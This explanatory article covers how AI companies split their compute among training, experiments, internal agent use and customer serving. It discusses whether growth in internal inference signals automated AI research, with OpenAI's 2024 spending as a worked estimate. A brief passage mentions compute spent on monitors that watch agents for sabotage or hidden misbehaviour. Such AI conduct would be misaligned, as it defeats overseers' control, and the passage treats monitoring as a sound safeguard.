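# How AI companies divide their compute, and what the division says about the automation of AI research

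## Where an AI company's compute goes, and why the division might reveal automation

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop large AI models and sell access to them. Both activities run on specialised chips in data centres, and people in the field call the work those chips do *compute*. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry.

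Analysts count compute in arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations), in hours of chip time, or in dollars. Converting one into another depends on *utilisation*, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. An Nvidia H800 chip can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second. A job that runs at a quarter of that speed performs about 890 quadrillion operations an hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that an hour on the chip costs $1.50 to $3.00, and that price is the same when a badly organised job performs fewer operations.

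*Training* makes a model by repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model does well at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. *Inference* is running the trained model to produce output, such as an answer to a customer's question. Denain and Wu object that popular accounts usually divide compute into just these two categories, when development includes much more than the run that produces a named model: companies also test ideas at various scales, generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release.

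### From first trial to paying customer

Suppose a researcher thinks that a different mix of training data would make the next model better at mathematics. Theory seldom settles this, so the researcher trains two small models that differ only in their data and compares them. Researchers call this kind of comparison an *ablation*. A company runs many ablations, then repeats the promising ones at larger scale, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Epoch AI notes that the trials that prepare for the main training run are often called "derisking runs". All of these trials use *experiment compute*, as does training models that the company keeps internal.

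The *final training run* comes next and produces the version that the company releases. It begins with *pre-training*, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. Hugging Face, which documented the making of its small model SmolLM3 in unusual detail, pre-trained it on 11 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Mid-training* is a shorter stage that adapts the model to something more specific. One part of SmolLM3's mid-training used another 100 billion tokens, under 1% of the pre-training amount, to increase the length of text the model can handle at once from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. *Post-training* turns the result into a usable assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Because the model has to produce all those attempts, this kind of training consists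 largely of inference, which makes it hard to count training and inference separately.

Companies also use compute for *evaluation*, which means testing a model's skill and safety during development and before release. After release, running the model for customers, called *external inference*, takes compute for as long as people use it.

Outsiders see the released model and sometimes a technical paper. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) criticizes such papers for showing only what worked and leaving out the late-night debugging. Ablations and debugging for Hugging Face's own model took more than 160,000 chip-hours, over half as many as the final run, according to a summary of the playbook, *What training a world-class LLM looks like*. The unseen share is larger at the three commercial developers that Denain and Wu could check, where final training runs account for a minority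 of *development compute*. This is the compute that goes into building and studying models, which companies report as research and development (R&D).

A model's final training run is the visible part of its development, but it can be a misleading guide to the total compute used. GPT-5's final run used less compute than that of OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5. Yet Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, including experiments, because OpenAI's development spending on compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about their experiments. Much of the money goes toward learning what works, and Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who picks up that knowledge could reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost.

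*Internal inference*, another use of the chips that has grown quickly of late, is running models for the company's own staff and for the software agents that work on their behalf. A coding agent takes an instruction, writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, and every step uses inference. These agents can help at any stage of a model's development, from writing the code for an ablation to monitoring the final run. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher made only modest use of them at the start of 2026 but worked with them daily by mid-August. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures this growth by valuing the use at the prices that outside customers pay.

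### The proposal to watch the split

If AI is taking over research work, internal inference is a natural place to look for signs of it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed that companies and outside researchers look there. The paper defines automation as the use of AI to carry out parts of AI research and development, from thinking up ideas and designing experiments to running them and analysing the results. Automation can range from a researcher asking a model for a few hypotheses to a company deploying whole teams of artificial researchers.

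Chan and colleagues want to track automation because its consequences could be large, whether good or bad. It could bring the benefits of AI sooner, but also its dangerous capabilities, perhaps faster than safety research or public institutions can keep up. Human oversight might weaken if fewer people understand how a new model was made, or improve if AI tools turn out to be good at catching errors. Knowing which of these is happening would help companies decide how much to spend on safeguards and governments decide what companies must report.

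The proposal contains 14 metrics. Some are experiments on models, some are surveys of staff, and some record research as it happens, such as how researchers divide their time. Others describe the organisation, including its headcount, its spending and the actions it permits AI systems to take. Metric 12, the distribution of compute, is one of these. It measures the compute, in FLOP, that a company uses for pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and external deployment (serving customers).

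Their central claim is that a shift of compute towards internal inference, especially relative to external deployment, could suggest that automation has increased. A person writing the code for an experiment uses almost no compute, but an agent writing the same code runs inference on the company's chips. As agents take over tasks from people, work that the company used to pay for in salaries should therefore show up as internal inference.

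Internal inference is compared with customer use because a growing company uses more compute for everything. Suppose a company uses 10 units of compute for internal inference and 100 for customers, and a year later uses 30 and 300. Its internal inference has tripled, but its *internal-to-external ratio* is still 0.1. If the second year's figures were instead 30 and 150, the ratio would double to 0.2, which uniform growth would not explain. Automation might explain it, but so might more efficient models or a change in the market.

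Chan and colleagues rate the metric as fairly feasible. Companies already track compute closely to control costs and to reserve hardware months ahead, and the main difficulty is sorting jobs into categories. Outsiders can make rough estimates from reports of spending, but they lack the finer detail. Competitors could learn a good deal from the full figures, so companies are unlikely to volunteer them.

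### Why benchmarks are not enough

A more familiar way to study automation is to test what AI can do. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed list of tasks, such as fixing bugs in real software or reproducing a published paper. Chan and colleagues include benchmarks among their 14 metrics as an early sign of what AI could take over, but they doubt that anyone can tell from a score how much work a company has handed over. Real research has vague goals, takes months and involves other people. Most of the benchmarks cover software engineering and leave out the choice of what to study. They usually test a model working alone, although people and models work together in a company. Some use tasks from public sources, which may have leaked into the training data.

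Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that once models score near the top, a test no longer separates a good model from a better one. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete. In a newsletter post that accompanied the paper, also titled *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues add that even the tests behind this measure are at risk of saturating quickly, although METR chose them with saturation in mind. In a METR update from November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

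Compute records do not depend on researchers' impressions of how much AI helps them. This is an advantage, because people judge their own productivity badly. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, describes an early 2025 experiment in which open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had little practice with the tools, so the error may be a different size at AI companies today.

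Compute figures are still only one kind of record. Chan and colleagues hold that no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly, and that several should be read together so that each makes up for the weaknesses of others. If internal inference rose at a company while its researchers moved from writing code to directing agents and checking their output, that would be much better evidence of automation than either change alone. If internal inference rose but the researchers' days looked the same as before, we would want to know what the extra compute was for. Timing is another reason to combine metrics, because many of the 14, including the compute split, show automation only after it has happened, while benchmark scores may give some warning.

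### Extent, speed-up and compute used

Three quantities are easy to confuse here. The *extent of automation* is how much of the research work AI does. The *speed-up* is how much faster research goes as a result. The *compute used* is how much compute the AI consumes in doing the work. Chan and colleagues' metric measures only the compute used.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures from November 2026, which show that agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and that top researchers run up agent bills of as much as $23,000 a day. The percentage bears on the extent of automation, although completing 46% of such tasks is not the same as doing 46% of the research. The $23,000 measures compute used. Neither figure measures a speed-up in research. OpenAI's own report, *Research acceleration* (2026), a sequel to the September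 report of the same title, lists agent usage under "inputs" and puts experiments and model capability under a separate heading, "outputs".

The amount of compute that AI agents use can overstate or understate how much research they have automated. An agent that attempts a repair fifty times and fails has used a lot of compute and done no useful research. If next year's model makes the same repair on the first attempt, AI is doing more of the work with less compute. Compute also doesn't measure how important the work is. In OpenAI's data for August 2026, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that its coding agents produced. If agents did take over the planning, that might be a major change but barely show up in the compute records.

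Extensive automation may not speed up research much. Chan and colleagues describe a company that has automated nearly everything except one activity, such as setting the direction of research, which still needs people and holds up the rest. Most indicators of automation would be high, but progress would be no faster than before. Automating that last activity could then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the indicators.

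Kwa estimates the gap between activity and progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that the other half of the job has become no faster. Kwa combines the two halves with the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic model that raises each input to the power of its share and multiplies the results. Eight times as much code then makes a researcher 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. But research also needs chips for experiments. Kwa gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute a weight of 0.45, an estimate from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. With no extra compute, research as a whole then goes 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast.

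So by this estimate, producing eight times as much code leads to less than twice as much research. The weights are guesses, others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, which would make the eightfold figure too high. But speed-ups on work other than coding would raise the estimate. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own numbers, saying that research has many possible bottlenecks, including compute, and that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as the use of agents.

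Measuring a speed-up directly takes evidence beyond compute records, and a good deal of access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and let it interview staff. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the estimate. Anthropic's safety policy, as Chan and colleagues describe it, also defines its threshold for automated research as a speed-up, with two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace compressed into one.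 Compute records alone could not show whether a company had crossed that threshold.

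## Sorting a company's compute into categories

An AI company already records most of what it needs to work out its compute split. The *scheduler*, the software that assigns chips to jobs, logs who submitted each job, how many chips it occupied and for how long. The company then has to label each job by purpose, do the same for the requests that staff and agents send to its models, and add up the compute for each purpose. Chan and colleagues suggest two classifiers for this, one to tag cluster jobs and one to tag internal agent and chat logs. They describe each in only a few words, but other groups have built tools similar to both.

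### Tagging the jobs

Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, sorted jobs this way at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Their logs cover March to August 2023 on two clusters, Seren and Kalos, which had 4,704 Nvidia A100 chips in total. The logs record each job's start and end times, number of chips, working directory, and whether it succeeded, failed or was cancelled. They inferred each job's type, such as pre-training, evaluation or debugging, from the division that submitted it and from details such as its name. They put jobs that fitted no type under "other". Adding up the chip-hours for each type gives its share of the compute.

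Counting jobs instead of chip-hours would give a very different split. In Kalos, evaluation made up 92.9% of jobs but used 0.8% of chip time, while pre-training made up 3.2% of jobs and used 94.0%. This concentration makes it easier to categorize the more than 680,000 jobs that the two clusters ran on their chips in six months. A classifier can mislabel thousands of small evaluation jobs without changing the split much, and a person can check the few hundred largest jobs by hand.

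It seems best to count every job under the purpose it had when it started, however it ended. About 40% of the Shanghai jobs failed, and the completed jobs used only 20–30% of the chip time, so counting only completed jobs would miss most of the compute. Many of the failed jobs also did useful work, since a long pre-training job often stops because of a hardware fault and then resumes from a saved copy.

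A job's purpose can be unclear while it is running. Hu and colleagues' "pre-training" type doesn't separate the run behind a released model from a large trial. Job names don't solve this, because the company may not yet know whether it will release the result when it names the job. The company therefore can't label a job a "final training run" until it releases the model, and it may then have to revise the split for earlier months.

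### Reading the agent and chat logs

Job tags are of little use for categorizing inference, because a single serving job can run for weeks and answer requests from thousands of people, including both customers and the company's own researchers. (The Shanghai laboratory served its models from a separate cluster, which Hu and colleagues left out.) Account records can separate staff from customers, but they don't show what the staff used the model for.

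For that step, Chan and colleagues point to Clio, a system developed at Anthropic (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). It uses AI models to summarise how people use Claude, so that no employee has to read the conversations. A model first extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as its language or the user's task. Clio turns the task description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and a standard algorithm called k-means groups similar embeddings into clusters. Another model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and summary. Since there may be thousands of clusters, Clio then arranges them in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start from "writing assistance" and narrow down to requests for help with a dark comedy.

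To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. To protect privacy, Clio instructs its models to omit personal details, discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts, and runs a final check to remove clusters that still contain private information.

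A company would have to change Clio before using it to measure how it divides its compute, mainly because Clio counts conversations rather than compute. If staff held 10,000 short chats of 2,000 tokens each and ran 100 agent sessions of 5 million tokens each, the agent sessions would account for 1% of the conversations but 96% of the tokens. The company would therefore need to weight each conversation, ideally by the compute it used.

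The privacy rule about small clusters could also exclude a large part of the internal inference. A dozen researchers who each direct hundreds of agents might use that much and still fall below the minimum number of accounts. Clio derives its categories from the data, so they may differ from one month to the next. This helps with finding unexpected uses but makes trends harder to measure. A company could run something like Clio once to draw up a list of purposes, then have a model assign every later log to that list.

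Even an accurate classifier distorts the measured size of a small category. Suppose that research takes 10% of internal inference and that the classifier mislabels 6% of research as other work and 6% of other work as research. It correctly labels 9.4 of the 10 percentage points of research but adds 5.4 points of other work, so the measured share is 14.8%. If research then doubles to 20%, the measured share rises to 23.6%, an increase of only about 60%. Staff could estimate the error rates by labelling a random sample of logs themselves, then use those rates to correct the totals.

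### Cases where the categories blur

The two classifiers can only apply boundaries that someone has drawn, and several kinds of work fall on both sides of the obvious ones.

Reinforcement learning mixes training with inference. The best public figures come from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), which gives a full account of the compute used for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. One group of chips, the generator, produced the model's attempts, and another, the trainer, adjusted the model. Of the project's 8.34 million chip-hours, the generator used 909,581 and the trainer 503,049. The generator does the same kind of computation as a service that answers customers, so sorting by kind of computation would put 11% of the project's chip-hours under internal inference, although no agent had done any research. A company that expanded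 its reinforcement learning would then seem to be automating its research. Sorting by purpose avoids this by putting both the generator and the trainer under post-training.

*Synthetic data*, meaning training text that a model has written, is harder to categorize. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that generating it for the model phi-4 took compute equal to about 25% of the pre-training budget, and calls this a relatively extreme case. The EU's AI Act counts such generation as training compute, but the Biden administration's executive order on AI did not, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its own estimates. Chan and colleagues' list of categories doesn't include it.

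If synthetic data counts as internal inference, a company that replaces web text with generated text will look more automated. That is partly right, since Chan and colleagues treat making datasets as part of research. Kimi K2's developers, for example, used models to generate practice environments for post-training, including tools, tasks and grading rubrics, which engineers might otherwise have had to build by hand. Counting that compute as training would hide this kind of automation, so a separate category for synthetic data seems better. It could also include the compute for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate outputs that a larger model must first produce. A company that buys its synthetic text from another developer will show none of this compute, because the seller runs the inference and counts it as service to a customer.

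The choice matters even more when an agent launches an experiment. A standard ablation at Hugging Face trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which takes eight Nvidia H100 chips about a day and a half, or roughly 290 chip-hours. Suppose an agent writes the code, starts the run and reads the results, using 3 chip-hours of inference. Internal inference is then either 3 chip-hours or 293, depending on whether the experiment counts as the agent's work.

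The smaller figure is more useful for Chan and colleagues' purpose, because a person who launched the same ablation would have used the same 290 chip-hours. But it omits the important fact that an agent ran the experiment. A second tag on each job could record whether a person or an agent launched it. The tags would show what share of experiment compute goes to jobs launched by agents, which would be interesting in its own right. For this to work, agents would need to submit jobs under their own accounts, because the scheduler's log attributes any job submitted under a researcher's account to the researcher.

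Some companies also run models that watch other agents for sabotage or hidden misbehaviour, and Chan and colleagues note that this monitoring could take significant compute. If agents use 100 units of compute and a new monitor uses another 20 to read their output, internal inference rises by 20% with no additional research. Leaving monitoring out of the count avoids this misleading increase but hides how much compute the company uses to supervise its agents, so monitoring should also be reported separately. Models that screen customers' requests belong with external inference.

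Finally, not everyone who uses a coding agent at an AI company is doing AI research. When Chan and colleagues count researchers, they leave out business and legal staff and staff who build products on top of existing models, but they don't leave the compute those staff use out of their compute metric. Suppose a company has 500 researchers and uses 100 units of internal inference, 60 of them for product engineers' agents. Dividing all 100 units by the number of researchers gives 0.2 units each, but the researchers used only 0.08 each. Sorting compute by department would be easy, but some people's work serves both research and products. For example, an engineer who makes inference faster helps both customers and research agents.

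Companies will categorize their compute differently, and Chan and colleagues warn that the companies' figures may therefore not be comparable. If companies reported the disputed items separately, readers could recategorize them and recalculate the totals. The trend within one company is more reliable than a comparison between companies, provided that the company keeps its rules the same or recalculates earlier months when it changes them.

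### FLOP, chip-hours, dollars and tokens

Chan and colleagues want the split in FLOP, but a scheduler records chip-hours. The conversion for each job is

FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation.

The first three terms are easy to find, but utilisation varies a lot between jobs. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the main training run of Hugging Face's SmolLM3 reached about 30% utilisation. The example below uses that figure for a final training run, and the other figures are made up. The company has one type of chip and uses a million chip-hours in the month.

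| Use | Chip-hours | Share of chip-hours | Utilisation | Share of FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 200,000 | 20% | 30% | 31% |
| Experiments | 400,000 | 40% | 20% | 41% |
| Internal inference | 100,000 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| External inference | 300,000 | 30% | 15% | 23% |

Internal inference is 10% of this month's compute in chip-hours and 5% in FLOP. The ratio of internal to external inference is 0.33 in chip-hours but 0.22 in FLOP, because in this example the company runs inference more efficiently for customers than for its internal agents.

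The choice of unit can also change the apparent trend. Suppose engineers double the utilisation of internal inference to 20%, and the agents do the same work in half the chip-hours. Internal inference drops to about 5% of chip-hours, which looks like a retreat from automation, but its share of FLOP stays the same. If the agents instead do twice the work in the original 100,000 chip-hours, their share of chip-hours stays at 10% while their share of FLOP nearly doubles. FLOP is the better measure of how much work the models do, while chip-hours better show how much scarce hardware the company allocates to its agents and can be read directly from the log. A company could reasonably publish chip-hours and the average utilisation for each category, so that others could calculate the FLOP.

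Olmo 3 is a real example of different units giving different splits, although Morrison and colleagues measured energy instead of FLOP. During reinforcement learning for the larger instruction-following model, the generator and the trainer each used 2,853 chip-hours, but the generator consumed 82% of the energy. Across the project's reinforcement learning, the trainer's chips spent about 75% of their time waiting for the generator.

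The gap between experiments and final runs is smaller in FLOP than in chip-hours, because experiments usually have lower utilisation and so perform fewer operations per chip-hour. In the table, the final run is 33% of all development compute in chip-hours but 43% in FLOP. Morrison and colleagues cite Denain and Wu on the difference in utilisation, but wrongly conclude that the gap would be even larger in FLOP.

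"Utilisation" has more than one meaning. The standard reading from an Nvidia chip is the fraction of time in which the chip is doing anything, and Hu and colleagues found medians of 97% and 99% for it in their two clusters. More detailed counters showed that the chips' processors were active only about 40% of the time, so using the first figure in the conversion would overstate the FLOP severalfold. Utilisation can be even lower during evaluation. In one coding test that Hu and colleagues examined closely, the chips were idle about half the time, while the job loaded the model and data or checked the programs that the model had written.

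Chip-hours are not comparable across different kinds of chip. The Allen Institute generated its synthetic data on AMD hardware at the Frontier supercomputer and listed those 4.9 million hours separately. Adding them to the 8.34 million Nvidia hours would make data generation 37% of the total, but it used only about 17% of the energy.

Dollars put different chips on one scale, and they are often the only data outsiders have. If a company uses one type of chip at one price, shares of dollars equal shares of chip-hours, but the two can differ when chip prices do. If the company in the table ran all its inference on older chips at half the price, internal inference would take 6% of the money. Tokens are useful for analyzing agent logs, and OpenAI uses them to break down its agents' work by research task. But tokens can't measure a company's whole compute split, because experiments don't produce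 tokens in the same sense. A token from a large model also takes more compute than one from a small model, so switching to a smaller model can cut compute while the token count stays the same.

### What the published records contain

No leading commercial developer has published a compute breakdown like the one for Olmo 3, so the job-level evidence comes from research institutes and smaller firms. In the Shanghai records, which are the oldest, pre-training took 69.5% of chip time in the Seren cluster and 94.0% in the Kalos cluster. These records predate the reasoning models that rely on heavy reinforcement learning. For Olmo 3, pre-training and its trials took 49% of chip-hours, mid-training and experiments on the data mix took 30%, and reinforcement learning took 17%. The comparison is loose because the Shanghai records cover a laboratory's general workload and the Olmo 3 figures cover a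 single project, but the shift away from pre-training fits what developers describe.

*SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) provides newer job records from one language-model project in Japan that had a cluster of 800 H100 chips to itself. As in Shanghai, most jobs were small and a few large ones took most of the chip time. Use shifted from large jobs to mid-sized ones as the project moved from initial training to refinement. The split for any one month can therefore depend heavily on where a company is in its development cycle, so a change measured over a year or more is more reliable than one between two neighbouring months.

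The share of compute used for trials varied widely between projects. For Olmo 3, development work such as ablations, parameter searches and failed runs took 82.2% of chip-hours. The share was 68.5% for pre-training, where the final runs are very large, and above 91% at every later stage. It was highest in mid-training, at 97.5%, because the team tried many mixtures of data. For Hugging Face's SmolLM3, ablations and debugging took only 37% of the total compute.

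Part of the difference comes from what each developer counted. Hugging Face's table covers pre-training and mid-training but leaves out most of post-training, the stage in which Olmo 3's trials used nearly all the compute. The 37% also includes 46,080 chip-hours for debugging and for a fault that forced the team to restart the main run after 1 trillion tokens. The restart was arguably part of making the final model, and moving those 46,080 hours would raise the final run's share from 63% to 74%.

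A change of denominator can be just as misleading. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reported that development had about 50% of the impact of training, which would be a third of the two combined. The 2026 paper on Olmo 3 restates this as about 50% of total compute and compares its own figure of 82.2% with it. If the earlier wording is right, development's share grew by more than the newer paper reports.

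Other developers leave the trials out. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 chip-hours for the stages behind a released model, and states that this excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and ablations. The figure also leaves out the inference used for translation. For one stage, it counts all the time the team had the cluster, including start-up and recovery from faults. If trials took the same share of compute as at Hugging Face, the total including trials would be around 84,000 chip-hours. With Olmo 3's share, it would be around 300,000.

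Morrison and colleagues' ledger shows, as they claim, that detailed accounting is practical even for a complicated project with many stages, but it shows this only for development compute. Neither their ledger nor any of these other records has a line for the inference that coding and research agents use.

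## Estimating the split from outside: OpenAI in 2024

Outsiders don't have a company's job logs, but they sometimes learn its total spending and can estimate the cost of training its released models. Epoch AI used both figures to estimate how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024. It took the company's spending on development compute from press reports, estimated the cost of the final training runs from technical evidence, and attributed the difference to everything else, such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

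OpenAI was a convenient case because it owned few chips in 2024 and rented its compute from cloud companies, so its cloud costs for that year cover practically all the compute it used. A company that owns its chips pays for them up front and runs them for years, so its purchases in one year are a poor guide to how much compute it used that year.

### The total: about $5 billion

The totals come from reports in The Information and The New York Times, based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The reports put training compute at $3 billion, inference at $1.8 billion, and research compute at $1 billion amortised over "multiple years". Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI adds the two together as development compute.

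Amortising a cost means spreading it over several years in the accounts. If OpenAI spread the cost of its 2024 research compute over two years, only half of it would appear in the 2024 figures. Epoch AI assumed this two-year schedule and so doubled the reported $1 billion to $2 billion. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion of development compute, and adding inference brings the total to $6.8 billion.

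The two-year schedule is a guess. On a one-year schedule, development compute would be $4 billion, and on a three-year schedule $6 billion. Doubling the $1 billion also assumes that none of it came from 2023, but a two-year schedule would carry half of 2023's research compute into the 2024 figures. If OpenAI used half as much research compute in 2023 as in 2024, it would have used only $1.33 billion in 2024. Development compute would then be about $4.3 billion, so the $5 billion may be somewhat too high even if the schedule is right.

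### The final run of GPT-4.5

By far the largest of the final runs was GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips that OpenAI used for it than about the number of operations they performed, so it priced the run directly:

cost = number of chips × days × 24 × price per chip-hour.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and from a third party's estimate. The run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. Cloud companies were charging around $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip. For each input, Epoch AI gave a range, with a 10% chance that the true value is below it and a 10% chance that it is above it.

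| Input | Low | High | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 |
| Days | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |

The geometric midpoint is the square root of the product of the low and high values. It suits quantities that could be wrong by some factor, because it is above the low value by the same factor as it is below the high value. Multiplying the midpoints gives about 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. Ordinary averages would give $480 million.

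The run would cost $130 million if all three inputs were at their low values and $1.19 billion if all three were at their high values. The three inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If they vary independently and each follows a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), there is an 80% chance that the cost was between about $205 million and $750 million.

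Pricing the run this way doesn't require guessing the utilisation, but it assumes that OpenAI used the whole cluster for GPT-4.5 throughout the run. If a fifth of the chips were used for something else, the run cost about $310 million.

### Adding the other models

For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the training compute in FLOP and converted it into dollars. Denain and Wu give the formula:

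cost = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

This estimate uses inputs that Denain and Wu chose for other companies: a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, a utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training, and the same price range as above. At the midpoint utilisation of 23%, a chip performs about 8.2 × 10^17 operations an hour. Epoch AI put the training compute of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model for most of 2024, at between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, with a midpoint of 2.2 × 10^25. Dividing that midpoint by a chip's hourly output gives about 27 million chip-hours, or $58 million.

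The same conversion gives rough costs for the rest, if each range covers its whole group of models.

| Models | Epoch AI's range for training compute | Cost at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP | $58 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | $8 million |
| Sora Turbo, which generates video | 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP | $26 million |
| Reasoning models, from o1-preview to the o3 preview | 1% to 30% of the GPT-4o models they presumably started from | $4 million |
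| Others, mainly updates of GPT-4o | 1% to 100% of GPT-4o | $6 million |

These add up to about $100 million. Adding GPT-4.5 brings the cost of the final runs to about $490 million, or 10% of the $5 billion. Denain and Wu give Epoch AI's own result as about $500 million in one place and 9.6% in another, so the hand calculation is very close to it.

The least certain row is Sora Turbo, whose range spans a factor of 100. At the top of that range, the model would cost $260 million and the total share would rise to about 15%. The reasoning models may also have cost more than the table shows, because their extra training was mostly reinforcement learning, which runs at lower utilisation. Denain and Wu put this utilisation at 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. The reasoning models would cost about $8 million with the first range and $26 million with the second, which hardly affects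 the total.

Denain and Wu's utilisation range is meant for the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections between chips. OpenAI probably achieved higher utilisation on H100s. At 40% utilisation, the models in the table would cost about $60 million instead of $100 million, and the share of final runs would be 9%.

### How far the result could move

The amortisation schedule affects the total but not the cost of the final runs, so its effect on the result is easy to calculate.

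| Schedule for research compute | Development compute | Final runs as a share of it | Inference as a share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $4 billion | 12% | 31% |
| Two years | $5 billion | 10% | 26% |
| Three years | $6 billion | 8% | 23% |

The costs of the runs are much less certain than the schedule. But even if every input for every model is set at the expensive end of its range, including 15% utilisation and $3 an hour, the final runs come to about $2.5 billion, just under half of the $5 billion. Final runs therefore very likely took a minority of OpenAI's development spending in 2024, though it is much harder to tell whether they took 6% or 16%.

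The final runs' share would be somewhat higher measured in FLOP than in money. If they reached 30% utilisation and everything else in development reached 20%, 10% of the spending would account for 14% of the FLOP.

Timing is a larger problem. Companies train models some months before releasing them, so Epoch AI compared OpenAI's spending in calendar year 2024 with the models released between April 2024 and March 2025, which it calls a rough heuristic. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and some of its training may have taken place in 2023. Without it, the final training runs' share would be about 9%. Conversely, if OpenAI trained a model in late 2024 and released it in April 2025, Epoch AI would have counted that model's final run among the experiments.

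GPT-4.5 alone accounts for about four-fifths of the cost of the final runs. If OpenAI had released it one quarter later, the same method would have put final runs at 2% of development compute in 2024, and the following year's share would have been higher, without any change in how OpenAI used its chips. A single year's figure is therefore weak evidence of a trend at a company that trains one very large model every year or two.

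### Checking the totals against later leaks

OpenAI showed investors the documents in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of the year were projections. Epoch AI warns against treating the figures as completely reliable but found them plausible. OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion and was losing a lot of money, which fits compute costs of around $6 billion. Spending $1.8 billion on inference would also leave a believable margin of about 50% on that revenue.

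Zitron (2026) has since published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified them. Revenue in 2024 was indeed $3.7 billion. Total costs were $12.48 billion, including stock pay, which The Information put at $4.4 billion. Fortune (2024) had reported that OpenAI projected a loss of $5 billion before stock pay, which implies costs of about $8.7 billion. Actual costs without stock pay were about $8.1 billion, so the projections for the last quarter can't have been far wrong overall.

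The accounts also limit how much OpenAI can have spent on development compute. It recorded $7.81 billion of research and development costs in 2024, including compute, pay and data. The amount left for compute depends on how much of the stock pay went to research staff, which isn't public. If research staff received three-quarters of it, about $4.5 billion is left for everything else. TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI’s Wild Financial Position* reports that the investor documents allowed $500 million for data and $700 million for salaries. Subtracting the data and some or all of the salaries leaves $3.3 billion to $4 billion for compute. If research staff received only half of the stock pay, the range is $4.4 billion to $5.1 billion.

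So the accounts are consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion but fit $4 billion somewhat better. The two-year assumption may have been wrong. Alternatively, the audited figures, like the investor documents, may include only the amortised part of the research compute, in which case OpenAI may still have used $5 billion worth.

The inference figure is less certain. Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share* reports, from a separate leak, that OpenAI spent $3.77 billion on inference in Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2024, about twice Epoch AI's estimate of $1.8 billion. The first three quarters alone came to $2.3 billion, so a bad projection for the last quarter can't explain the gap. Willison (2024) also quotes a higher estimate, $4 billion, made that July by a person who knew the servers OpenAI rented from Microsoft. That person said ChatGPT was running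 on about 290,000 of the cluster's 350,000 chips (in Nvidia A100 equivalents).

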